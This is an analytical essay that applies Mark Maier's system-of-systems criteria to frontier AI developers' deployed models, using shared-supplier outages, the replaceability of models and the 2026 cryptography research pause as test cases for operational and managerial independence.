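# Maier's five system-of-systems traits applied to the deployed models of frontier AI developers

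## Maier's five traits and the set of AI models they are applied to

A system of systems is a set of interacting systems, each useful and managed on its own, that together do something none does alone. The Internet is the usual example. Thousands of organisations run computer networks for their own reasons, and because those networks exchange data under shared rules, a reader in Lagos can open a page stored in Oslo. In *Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems* (1998), Mark Maier, then an engineer at the Aerospace Corporation in Virginia, tried to define what distinguishes a system of systems from a single very large system. Engineers still cite the paper more than any other for a definition, and they usually summarise it as five traits: operational independence, managerial independence, geographic distribution, emergent behaviour and evolutionary development.

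At first glance, Maier's traits seem to fit today's AI models fairly well. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and several Chinese laboratories train their own models, offer them separately and replace them often, and nobody is in charge of all of them. Here, "the collection" means all the models that these frontier developers (the firms building the most capable AI) have deployed, and any links between them. The collection may be a system of systems, or only a number of similar products on the market at the same time. The difference matters for oversight, because an inspector who checks products one by one will miss whatever arises between them.

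### Models, deployments and agents

A large language model is a neural network that developers train on large amounts of text to predict the next word. Training produces the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Copies with the same weights are the same model, wherever they run. A deployment is a model used in a particular product or service, with its own instructions, tools and operator, so the same model may serve a bank's help desk and a hospital's note-taking software at once. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) describes the deployed model as one software component of a larger system that also includes sensors and data storage.

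An agent is a model connected to software that lets it plan, act, observe the result and repeat. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls that software the harness and describes the cycle as gathering context, taking action and observing the outcome. A chatbot that answers one question and stops is not an agent. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) points out that a system is not an agent just because it contains a language model.

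A constituent system is one of the independent systems that make up a system of systems. The natural candidate here is a deployment of a model, because weights do nothing until someone runs them. It is harder to decide whether two deployments of the same model count as one constituent or two, since both have all of that model's flaws.

### The five traits

A much-repeated wording of the list comes from Sage and Cuppan (2001), in *On the Systems Engineering and Management of Systems of Systems*.

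Operational independence means that each constituent could still do useful work if someone took the whole apart. A taxi that leaves a dispatch network can still pick up passengers on the street, whereas a gearbox removed from the taxi can't do anything useful on its own.

Managerial independence means that each constituent system has its own managers, who acquire it and run it at least partly for their own purposes. Airlines at an airport share runways and transfer passengers to one another, but each buys its own aircraft and sets fares in its own interest.

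Geographic distribution means that the parts are far enough apart that they exchange mainly information, not matter or energy, as weather stations in different countries exchange readings. *Agent-Based Modeling of Systems of Systems*, by Soyez, Morvan and colleagues, applies this strictly to driverless vehicles in container ports. When two vehicles couple together to carry a 40-foot container, they no longer count as separate constituents.

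Emergent behaviour arises from the interaction between constituents, and no single constituent produces it alone. For example, a traffic jam can move backwards along a motorway while every car in it moves forwards.

Evolutionary development means that a system of systems is never finished, because people keep adding, changing and removing parts and purposes. The US Postal Service is an example. Abbott (2006), in *Open at the Top; Open at the Bottom*, notes that it added zip codes, moved letters onto scheduled airliners and introduced machines that read addresses, while customers kept using envelopes and stamps in much the same way.

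### Two criteria, not five

In 1998 Maier used only two of the five traits as tests for a system of systems, though all five are commonly mistaken for tests. The components must be able to operate usefully apart, and they must in fact operate under separate management, at least in part for their own purposes. An assemblage that fails either test is not a system of systems, however complex or widely spread its parts are.

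Maier deliberately rejected distance as a defining criterion, although earlier writers had defined systems of systems by size and geographic spread. He argued that a classification is useful to an engineer only if the things on either side of the line need different treatment in design, development or operation. An air defence network with one strong buyer and one command poses the same problems whether it sits on a single warship or covers hundreds of square miles. If independent organisations built the parts and still partly command them, putting everything on one ship does not turn the parts into one system. Maier thought distance did little beyond limiting the connections engineers can use, since only neighbouring parts can share power or the very fastest data links.

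The same network illustrates the two criteria. It consists of radars, missile batteries, command centres and the communications that join them. The network is a system of systems if no single body buys or commands the parts and each part can and does work alone. If one body instead buys and runs all the same equipment and removes every duplicate capability, so that a battery can no longer find a target without the central radar, the network is a single system. A single missile is not a system of systems either, because its motor, body and sensor have no use apart from each other.

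This example relies heavily on redundancy. A battery with its own radar looks wasteful while the central radar works. Maier accepts that a system of systems always costs more than a single system designed for the same purpose, because its parts duplicate one another's abilities.

A network under central command can still be a system of systems. Maier counts most integrated air defences as examples, even though they belong to one military command structure. Separate programme offices buy the parts, separate units run them, and as a last resort the defences can fall back on a gunner with binoculars. The International Space Station is a less clear example. Different national agencies were building its components, but the components could do very little alone, and the station could not stay in orbit without one particular Russian part.

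Sage and Cuppan credit the list of five traits to Maier's 1998 paper, but the paper contains no such list. It mentions geographic spread and evolution as things that systems of systems "commonly, though not always" have. Emergence could not have served as a criterion, because every system has it under Maier's definition, including a bicycle. He defines a system as an assemblage that produces behaviour none of its components produces individually.

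The five traits most likely come from an earlier version of the paper, which appeared in the proceedings of the 1996 symposium of the International Council on Systems Engineering. Maier mentions that version in a footnote, and Abbott dates the argument to 1996. If so, Maier had cut the five traits to two criteria by the time the journal published the paper, while much of the field kept the longer list. Smith, Harikumar and Ruth (2011), in *An Army-Centric System of Systems Analysis (SoSA) Definition*, describe the five as characteristics that most authors think a system of systems should have, and they credit Maier with identifying them first.

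The Systems Engineering Body of Knowledge (SEBoK), the profession's standard online reference, is inconsistent about whether the five traits are criteria. Its article *Systems of Systems (SoS)* calls them "characteristics (not criteria)", but its *Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems* (2025) summarises the 1998 paper as defining five "characteristics of, or criteria for" systems of systems.

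Other authors require only a majority of the five traits. Sage and Cuppan apply the name when "all or a majority" are present, and the engineer Mo Jamshidi used a majority rule in 2005 (Brook, 2016, *On the Nature of Systems of Systems*). A majority rule is attractive because no definition had won general acceptance and it can include real cases that lack one or two traits. For example, the air defences of a warship are not spread out, and Abbott treats the US Postal Service as a system of systems although one government agency owns and operates it.

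The majority rule also changes which systems qualify. There are ten ways to have exactly three of the five traits, and only three of them include both operational and managerial independence. For example, a company's national network of lightning detectors would qualify with neither, because the detectors are far apart, the company keeps adding new ones, and it takes several together to locate a strike. One firm runs the whole network, and a detector is almost useless on its own. *Emergence and Complexity of Systems of Systems* sharply criticizes this style of definition for relying on observation alone and not explaining why these traits are the relevant ones. That criticism is fair to the majority rule but unfair to Maier, whose definition the same chapter describes as consistent with the rule.

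The choice of rule matters for AI models because almost any group of online services has two of the traits, geographic distribution and evolutionary development. Their data centres are far apart, and their owners update them constantly. Under a majority rule, the collection of models would need only one more trait. Under Maier's rule, those two traits don't count, and operational and managerial independence are both essential. At first sight the collection has both. Claude would still write code if Google withdrew Gemini, and Google and Anthropic decide separately what to train and what to charge for it.

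### Four types, by central authority

Maier also classified systems of systems by how much authority a central body has over them. In a directed system of systems, a central body builds and manages the whole for specific purposes. The constituents can work alone, but their operation is normally subordinate to those purposes, as in most integrated air defence networks. In a collaborative one, the central body cannot compel anyone to comply. For example, the Internet Engineering Task Force works out technical standards for the Internet but cannot enforce them, although the large network operators can refuse to carry traffic from those who ignore the standards. A virtual system of systems has no central management and no agreed purpose. Maier's examples are the World Wide Web and national economies, in which large-scale behaviour emerges and is maintained by "relatively invisible mechanisms".

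Ten years later, Dahmann and Baldwin (2008) added the acknowledged type in *Understanding the Current State of US Defense Systems of Systems*. They looked at eighteen military programmes and organisations and found that the systems of systems there fell between directed and collaborative. Each had its own objectives, manager and budget, as a directed system does, but its constituents kept their own management, funding and authority. The four types are usually listed in order of decreasing central authority as directed, acknowledged, collaborative and virtual.

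The boundaries between the types are unclear in practice. Axelsson, in *A Refined Terminology on System-of-Systems Substructure and Constituent System States*, says it is difficult to be sure which type a concrete example belongs to. Sommerville, in *Refining Maier's classification of systems of systems*, doubts that anyone has the authority that "directed" implies, since managers always end up negotiating. He instead classifies cases by governance. The constituents may belong to one organisation, their owners may accept the binding decisions of a voluntary body, or the owners may form a coalition with no formal rules, though their managers still warn each other before changing a data format.

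The collection has no central manager and no agreed purpose, so virtual is the obvious type to consider first. Dahmann and Baldwin describe virtual as the type in which the systems "don't know about each other". Maier imposed no such condition, and his example of a virtual system, the World Wide Web, is made up of sites that link to one another. Rival AI developers are well aware of each other, so the collection can be virtual in Maier's sense but hardly in Dahmann and Baldwin's.

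### Is the collection a system at all?

Sorting by type assumes that the constituents form a whole, and meeting the two criteria proves little unless they do. A bakery and a lighthouse are both useful and separately managed, but nobody would call the pair a system. The 2019 international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 21839 supplies the missing condition. According to the definition SEBoK reproduces from it, the constituents must interact to provide a "unique capability" that none of them has alone.

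That capability is difficult to name for the collection. Soyez and colleagues, applying the requirement to their port vehicles, write that if one vehicle were enough for all the transport tasks, the system of systems would have no reason to exist. Leading AI models overlap heavily in what they can do. A lawyer who puts one question to three chatbots and compares the answers gets a check that no single chatbot provides, but the lawyer does the checking. Many of the effects that worry people, such as an error passing from one model's output into another's, are behaviours of the whole but not capabilities in any ordinary sense.

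Maier's virtual type requires large-scale behaviour to emerge, but says this behaviour "may be desirable", so behaviour that nobody wants also counts. The collection could therefore meet Maier's definition even if it fails the ISO one. Both definitions require interaction, and how much there is depends on which models one looks at.

Models that run side by side without interacting do not form a system, whatever they have in common. If a student in Madrid asks ChatGPT about an essay while a farmer in Kenya asks Gemini about maize, neither model affects the other. The two models may still give the same wrong answer to a question, perhaps because both learned from the same mistaken web page. This is a coincident failure, in which two or more systems fail on the same input or at the same time. It requires a common cause, but the systems do not have to interact.

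Other models affect each other without communicating directly, through users, web text and suppliers. A programmer pastes code from one developer's model into a session with another's. A blog post that one model wrote ends up in the training data for a rival developer's next model. When two developers rent computers from the same supplier, a surge in demand at one leaves less capacity for the other. But if the supplier breaks down, that is again a common cause of problems for both.

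Finally, agents can exchange messages. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) defines a multi-agent system as a computer-based system of several interacting intelligent agents. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) notes that such agents may run on the same language model or on different ones. Suppose a manufacturer's purchasing agent, built on one developer's model, negotiates with a supplier's sales agent, built on another's. Each agent serves its own owner's purposes and has other work to do. Together they can reach a deal, which neither could do alone. On a small scale, this arrangement meets both Maier's criteria and the ISO definition.

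Axelsson calls a system "prepared" if it could join a system of systems, and a constituent once it does. Constituents that have formed links with each other make up a "constellation", and those not currently in one are passive. Constellations can be brief. A platoon of lorries driving close together to save fuel seldom lasts more than a few hours. The haggling agents form a constellation while they negotiate. Models that run side by side are prepared at most. Indirect links fit the scheme poorly, because joining requires the other constituents to become aware of the newcomer, and a model can be trained on a rival's blog posts without any information about their source.

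On that strict reading, the collection contains many systems of systems rather than one. Most of them are probably small and short-lived, and a large number of models belong to none.

### Systems that nobody meant to build

The case for a looser reading is that a system of systems can arise by accident. Maier writes that a virtual system "may be deliberate or accidental", and nobody planned a national economy as a whole. SEBoK reports that many systems of systems exist unrecognised. Some authors call them accidental and others prefer "discovered", since people notice them only when they become significant. *Steampunk System of Systems Engineering* (2013) uses Britain's railways as a case study. There were about 150 individual railways in the 1840s, and by the 1870s they worked as a collaborative system of systems. AI developers might be on a similar path. They compete, and none of them set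 out to build a joint system, but their models increasingly work on each other's output.

Maier's text supports this argument less than the one sentence suggests. Earlier in the paper he says that the integrated system exists because the developers of its parts made "deliberate decisions" to collaborate, and that the decision is ongoing. That description fits the Internet well but hardly fits an accidental system. In 1998 he already thought "collaborative systems" might be a better name than "system of systems", and in 2016, in private correspondence that Brook reports, he regretted the old term and preferred "Systems that agglomerate for a purpose". That phrase would exclude the collection, which has no common purpose.

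The more serious worry is that almost anything qualifies if a system of systems can arise by accident and be maintained by invisible mechanisms. All the restaurants in a city are independent in both of Maier's senses, and they affect each other through customers, rents and the price of fish, so they might count as a system of systems. Sage and Cuppan concede that in a formal sense nearly anything could, even a personal computer with its monitor and disk drive. Brook accepts this consequence and tentatively proposes making coupling the defining factor and everything else secondary. Abbott, by contrast, complains that common definitions fail to distinguish a system of systems from a mere collection of systems. He reserves the term for an environment of shared standards and interfaces in which other systems operate, such as the economy. On that view, AI models are new participants in the economy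 and the Internet, and there is no need to posit another system that contains them.

Axelsson observes that a group inside a larger system of systems can itself be a system of systems, which partly weakens Abbott's version but does not resolve the restaurant example. Maier's standard for his own classification can help there. He held that a label has to mark a difference in how people should design or run the things it covers. A health inspector learns nothing new about any kitchen from hearing a city's restaurants called a system of systems. The label would be useful for two developers' models if somebody could identify a specific link between them, and an effect of that link that tests of each model alone would not reveal.

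## Outages that stopped rival AI services at the same time

On 18 November 2025 the websites of ChatGPT and Claude both failed for about three hours. OpenAI and Anthropic are rivals and run their models separately, but both companies' websites relied on Cloudflare, whose network stands between a website and its visitors. Cloudflare keeps copies of pages in data centres near those visitors and filters out attacks and unwanted automated traffic. About 20% of websites use it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025). Users also reported failures that morning at other services, including X, Spotify, Uber and the chatbot service Character AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

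A shared failure like this may count against operational independence, the first of Maier's two criteria, depending on what failed.

### The Cloudflare outage step by step

In *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (2025), Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, traced the outage to a single oversized file. Cloudflare scores each request for how likely it is to come from a bot, an automated program. The file lists the traits of a request, called "features", that the scoring software considers. A database query generates a new list every five minutes, and Cloudflare sends it to every machine in its network to keep up with new kinds of bots.

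At 11:05 UTC, Cloudflare's engineers began to change the database's permissions, which let users see a second set of tables. The query behind the feature list did not specify which set to read, so it now read both and filled the list with duplicates. The software had a limit of 200 features, which had seemed like plenty because the list normally held about 60. The new list exceeded the limit, and the software crashed instead of falling back on the previous list. The first visitors saw error pages at 11:28.

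For a while the whole network kept recovering and failing again. The change had reached only part of the database, so every five minutes the query could produce a good list or a bad one. The engineers at first suspected an attack, especially when Cloudflare's status page, which runs on separate equipment, coincidentally failed at the same time. At 13:05 they moved two services, including the one that handles logins, to an older version of the software, which reduced the damage. They stopped sending out new lists at 14:24 and had a good one in place by 14:30. The last services recovered at 17:06.

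The AI models themselves kept running. OpenAI (2025) reported that some users could not open the websites of ChatGPT, its video service Sora or the company itself between about 11:30 and 14:40. ChatGPT's phone apps worked throughout, as did OpenAI's API, through which other companies' software sends requests to the models. In notices reproduced in IsDown's *Elevated errors on claude.ai* (2025), Anthropic listed only the claude.ai website as affected and blamed an unnamed "third-party vendor". Anthropic declared the incident over at 15:20.

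An office worker who opened ChatGPT in a browser that morning may have seen an error page, while a shop's software still got answers from the same model through the API. If each deployment counts as a constituent system, some constituents failed while others with the same weights kept working.

The outage also affected Cloudflare's customers differently. Those on the newer version of its software got error pages. Those on the older version got no errors, but every visitor received a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked suspected bots could turn away real people. Prince adds that customers who did not use the scores to block bots noticed nothing.

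### Three outages on one morning in 2026

On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, all had outages within a few hours. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, observed that outages are common but that all three going down at once is unusual. The times below are in UTC and come from WIRED. The companies gave the causes either to WIRED or in notices described in Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026).

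| Service | Start | End | Cause the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 13:23 | 16:16 | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok | 13:30 | 17:05 | An outage at a computing centre in Memphis, Tennessee |
| ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex | 14:43 | 15:17 | A routing error |

Cloudflare, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure reported no outages that day, and OpenAI did not blame an outside company, although a shared supplier had again seemed the obvious cause.

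The evidence of a link between Claude and Grok is stronger. Their outages began seven minutes apart, and SpaceXAI apologised to its "impacted compute partners", meaning companies that rent its computers. According to ITPro, Anthropic signed a deal in May to rent all the computing capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis. The Memphis outage therefore probably explains at least part of Claude's outage, but this is an inference, because SpaceXAI did not name the partners and Anthropic did not say whose infrastructure had failed.

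The AI Downside's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Went Down at the Same Time* (2026) raises the possibility that people who could not reach one chatbot rushed to another and overloaded it. This would be more interesting for Maier's account than a shared supplier, because the rival services would be affecting each other through their users. The timing fits, since ChatGPT failed more than an hour after Claude and Grok. Something similar happened within Cloudflare's own services in 2025, when a backlog of people trying to log in overwhelmed the page where customers manage their accounts, shortly after engineers had fixed the original fault. But OpenAI attributed its outage to a routing error. It also recorded a second period of errors later that morning, for which Xinhua gives no cause. The idea remains a guess without traffic figures from OpenAI.

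Some services kept working. Google recorded no incident for Gemini, although a few users reported problems. Claude's Sonnet model mostly stayed up while the larger Opus model returned errors. SpaceXAI's API failed in the United States but not in Europe, according to *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok simultaneously hit by major outages*.

### Independent of each other, but not of their suppliers

Rival models meet Maier's test of operational independence because Gemini and Claude can run without ChatGPT. The September outage came close to testing this in practice, since three developers' services were wholly or partly unavailable and Google recorded no failure of its own.

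Some products combine models from several developers. Quartz (2026) reports that the delivery company DoorDash gives lower-level work to Kimi K2.6, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and that its research lab has also praised Anthropic's Fable 5. A product that divides its work between two such models might stop if either disappeared, but the remaining model would still be useful to everyone else, which is enough to meet Maier's test.

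Components can pass the test even if they depend on the same suppliers. Two taxi firms that fill up at the only petrol station in town are operationally independent because either can carry passengers if the other closes, but neither can do so for long if the petrol station closes. ChatGPT and Claude, or at least their websites, shared a supplier in this way in November 2025.

Shared suppliers such as Cloudflare arguably sit outside the system, even though the failure of one can stop several AI services at once. Removing the central radar similarly disables Maier's fully centralised air defence network, but that radar exists to serve the network, whereas Cloudflare serves millions of websites that have nothing to do with AI. A developer can also buy a similar service elsewhere, although not in the middle of an outage.

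The objection is stronger when the supplier is also an AI developer. SpaceXAI trains Grok and rents computers to Anthropic. Google makes Gemini and provides cloud services and chips on which Claude runs. Losing Gemini or Grok would not affect Claude, but Claude would lose a good deal of computing capacity if Google or SpaceXAI shut down altogether. The models are therefore more operationally independent of one another than the companies are.

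Anthropic reduces this risk by using several suppliers. Customers can reach Claude through Anthropic's own API, Amazon's Bedrock service or Google's Vertex AI, and the model runs on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's graphics processors and Google's tensor processing units (McAllister, 2025, *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*). ITPro also lists Microsoft and the chip company Broadcom as infrastructure suppliers. Some of these companies have invested in Anthropic.

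Using several kinds of chip makes Claude harder to run, because engineers must adapt it to each one and keep its answers equally good on all of them. In August and early September 2025, three infrastructure bugs intermittently made Claude's answers worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) notes that outside engineers saw the episode as a sign of how hard it is to run one service on three hardware platforms. Having several kinds of chip also did not help in the November outage, because visitors to claude.ai went through Cloudflare regardless of which chips would have answered them.

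Maier observed in 1998 that separate operation does not rule out network-wide failures. He wrote that a decentralised network like the Internet should in principle resist them better than a centralised one, but both the Internet and the centrally controlled telephone system had suffered them. The deployed models are operationally independent, but this does not guarantee that rival services will fail at different times.

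### Why distance matters little

The trait of geographic distribution depends on what the constituents exchange. AI models exchange only information, not fuel or freight, so the collection has this trait. It would have it even if every model ran in the same building, because two models in neighbouring racks send each other the same text and code that they would send from opposite sides of the world.

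A model runs in more than one location. Claude runs in many data centres, on computers belonging to Amazon, Google and SpaceX, among others, and some of these data centres also serve its rivals. Google runs both Gemini and Claude on its own chips, and SpaceXAI's Memphis operation serves both Grok and Anthropic. A company that buys Claude and Grok to have two unrelated suppliers may therefore depend on Memphis's power supply for both.

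Distance protects a service against local problems such as a fire or a power cut. On 3 September 2026, a SpaceXAI customer with access to the European API could have kept working. Distance within the United States was less useful, because the company's eastern and western API regions failed together. If both depended on Memphis, which SpaceXAI has not confirmed, customers who used one region as a backup for the other were not protected against a failure there.

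Distance between machines may offer no protection against a software fault. Cloudflare's machines are spread across the world, which would have helped if one data centre had flooded. But the company deliberately sent each new feature list to all of them within minutes, so the faulty list reached distant machines as easily as nearby ones. ThousandEyes (2025), a network monitoring service, found that the errors came from servers that failed to process requests, not from lost network connections.

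Maier's decision to leave distance out of his definition therefore looks right for AI services. An inspector can better judge whether two services could fail together by checking their suppliers and which machines receive the same software update than by measuring the distance between them.

### How easily a customer can replace a model

A system is severable if any part can be removed while the rest keeps working. A model can be severable from other developers' models and still be hard to remove from a customer's product. For example, a bank's help desk could depend on how one model reads forms, even though many other models are for sale.

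In November 2026 Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of two US House committees, warned about this kind of dependence on Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. In *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, Smalley (2026) summarised their warning that if the models become established in American companies, removing them will take several years and cost taxpayers billions.

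The chairs' own foreword to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) report is less definite. They apply the phrase "takes years" to a general pattern of foreign technology spreading before Washington reacts. Their main example is network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to replace. They write that replacing products derived from AI models "can take months of work".

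Their stronger argument is that the models are hard to find. Anyone can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing its origin. Anysphere, the company behind the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on one from Moonshot AI, and the public learned of this only after an independent developer identified the original. A company cannot remove a model it does not know it has, so years may be a fair estimate for removing the models from the whole American economy, even if removing one from a single product takes months.

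Evidence from DoorDash suggests that the time needed to stop using a model varies greatly. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the company told the committees it had deployed 25 families of Chinese models on which it had spent at least $5,000 each in computing and operating costs. DoorDash estimated that it could stop using most of them almost immediately, but that one was embedded in a larger system and might take six months to replace. The company was under investigation and had a reason to make its dependence look small, and the committees did not publish a trial in which it removed any of the models.

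Lindy, a startup that had used Anthropic's models, moved all its traffic to DeepSeek-V4, a Chinese model, in 2026. Its founder, Flo Crivello, told Michigan Public that the new model was ten times cheaper and had saved the company millions of dollars (*American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reports that Airbnb and Siemens were also experimenting with moving daily operations to Chinese models. These moves show that a product can keep working after a change of developer. Companies might still resist changing back, since Lindy, for example, would face a much larger bill even if the engineering were easy.

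Airbnb would have more to replace than most companies if it stopped using Chinese models. It uses adapted versions of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, in an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day. Another version summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Both run on servers in the United States, and Airbnb has no commercial agreement with a Chinese developer, so Alibaba has no service to switch off. The models could keep working even if Alibaba went out of business, which makes them unusually independent of their developer and harder for a government to remove.

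A customer who needs a day to connect a second model during an outage gains nothing if the first is back in three hours, so the second has to be connected and tested in advance. On 3 September, Gemini had no recorded incident and Claude's Sonnet model was mostly available, so The AI Downside overstates the case when it calls "if ChatGPT is down I'll just use Claude" a useless plan for that day. Its claim that customers have no reliable way to check whether two services share a weak point is fair, given that SpaceXAI did not even say which partners its outage had affected. In November 2025, ChatGPT's users did not even need a second developer, because they could have switched from the website to the phone app.

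## The December 2026 cryptography findings and who decides for the developers

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it, and banks, messaging apps and web browsers rely on it. Both companies had told the US government first, and it had reportedly asked them to stop looking for more weaknesses.

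The episode is a good test of managerial independence, Maier's second criterion, because rival companies behaved almost identically for several weeks. Each company may have reached the same decision alone, the companies may have agreed on it, or the government may have decided for them.

### How the findings became public

Anthropic had published earlier work of this kind. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (28 July 2026) describes improved attacks on two algorithms. The attacks did not endanger any system in use.

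Private talks between the leading developers and the Trump administration also began that summer, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US code-breaking agency, that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

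The NSA then asked for a pause. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, cites two anonymous sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all complied. According to one of them, Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, and Google's nearly stopped in November. VandeHei was less sure that every company had stopped. Faisal's *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (2026) relays a New York Times report that the agency also wanted any further research confined to a small team that coordinates closely with it.

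The public learned most of this within a week. On 2 December the NSA urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to quantum-resistant encryption (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). This encryption, also called post-quantum cryptography, uses mathematics that should withstand quantum computers. In a joint statement with two other federal offices that day, the NSA disclosed that AI companies had reported discoveries affecting cryptography now in use, but it saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Eight companies, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, endorsed the advice in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), which sets no deadline.

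The warnings confused even security experts, and the price of bitcoin fell sharply. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the 5 December statement as an attempt by the companies, coordinated with the administration, to calm people down. The White House reposted the statement within hours.

### What the two companies promised

Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI each published the statement on its own website with its own name first. Their firmest commitment was to finish moving their own systems to the post-quantum standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned. They also said they had restricted access to the findings, had tightened security around their most capable models, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates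 of discovery.

The companies did not mention a pause. Neither promised to show future findings to the government or the other company before publishing them, and neither has a remedy if the other misses the deadline. They also did not say whether they had found the same weaknesses.

The two companies cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. Endorsing that argument would be odd if they had freely chosen to stop such research. It makes more sense if they had complied with a request they disliked, or hoped to influence the rules the NSA was drafting.

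The shared deadline looks agreed, and the companies must at least have agreed to announce it together. But they might have chosen similar dates independently, since both had heard the same government advice and knew from their own work how serious the problem was. There is also a practical reason to move together, because an encrypted connection works only if both ends support the same method. A company that switches early gets limited protection until its customers and suppliers follow.

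### Who decided on the pause

Each explanation of the episode corresponds to a different type of system of systems, and each would leave different evidence.

| Explanation | Type | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decided for itself | Virtual | One company resumes the research without consulting anyone, and nothing happens to it |
| The companies agreed among themselves | Collaborative | A pact between them, or pressure from the others on a company that breaks it |
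| The government coordinates, but companies can refuse | Acknowledged | A company turns down an NSA request and still releases its models as planned |
| The government decides | Directed | Companies need the NSA's permission to resume, and it can punish them if they don't ask |

The most informative event would be a refusal, and nobody has reported one.

Some evidence suggests that the companies decided separately. If Reuters' sources are right, Anthropic paused about a month before Google, whereas a pact would normally start on one date. Anthropic also did not stop publishing about cryptography altogether. On 30 November, in the middle of its reported pause, it published a theoretical attack on the post-quantum standards. Independent cryptographers judged the attack impractical, and the companies later said it was unrelated to the weaknesses they reported to the government. The work may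 have been older, or the pause may not have covered it.

The companies were making other decisions separately. In early September OpenAI announced that it would release its Astra model broadly but initially limit the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public, and each wanted to convince investors that it had the better business.

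They had cooperated voluntarily before. Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025) reports that each ran safety tests on the other's public models in the summer of 2025. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) describes an open letter they signed in August 2026 with Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other companies, which warned that organisations had only months to prepare for cyberattacks that use AI. But stopping a promising line of research is a greater sacrifice than signing a letter or running tests, and every report of the pause traces it to the NSA. A voluntary agreement therefore explains the joint statement better than it explains the pause.

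The evidence for government authority is stronger. VandeHei reports that the NSA issued its public warning sooner than the companies expected, so they apparently did not control the timing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that the government had "correctly" decided that it should settle how such sensitive work proceeds and who sees the results. VandeHei also reports that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models", and compares this to a secret regulatory regime. That would be direct control over what developers deploy. However, VandeHei does not identify the models or any law the administration used, so it is hard to judge how much choice the developers had.

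According to Reuters' sources, the NSA has shown the companies proposed rules that would require US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry and let the agency see significant findings first. The rules would also limit what commercial users of AI can do to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

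A voluntary promise can also become more binding. On 29 September six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, joined President Trump's White House Accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary deal on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Less than ten weeks later Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, publicly reminded the companies that they had committed in the accord to act responsibly. The White House was also considering giving the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

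On cryptography, the US developers look most like constituents of an acknowledged system of systems. The NSA has its own objective and asks for cooperation, while the developers keep their own money and staff. If the proposed rules become binding, the arrangement will move towards the directed type. This applies only to cryptography, and nobody has suggested that the NSA controls other decisions, such as the price of Claude or the languages Gemini supports.

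### Shared investors and a shared forum

The developers also have owners in common. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. A month later, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion. Amazon had pledged $8 billion to Anthropic by the end of 2024. Amazon and Nvidia joined OpenAI's funding round in February 2026, so all three companies have invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Google, which competes with Anthropic through Gemini, owned 14% of Anthropic in early 2025, according to court filings that The New York Times obtained.

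An investor with stakes in two rivals has less reason to want a price war between them. Its ability to prevent one depends on its rights as an investor. Google's stake in Anthropic came with no voting rights or board seat. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority examined that partnership in 2024 and concluded that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic. In 2025 it concluded that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI but did not control it.

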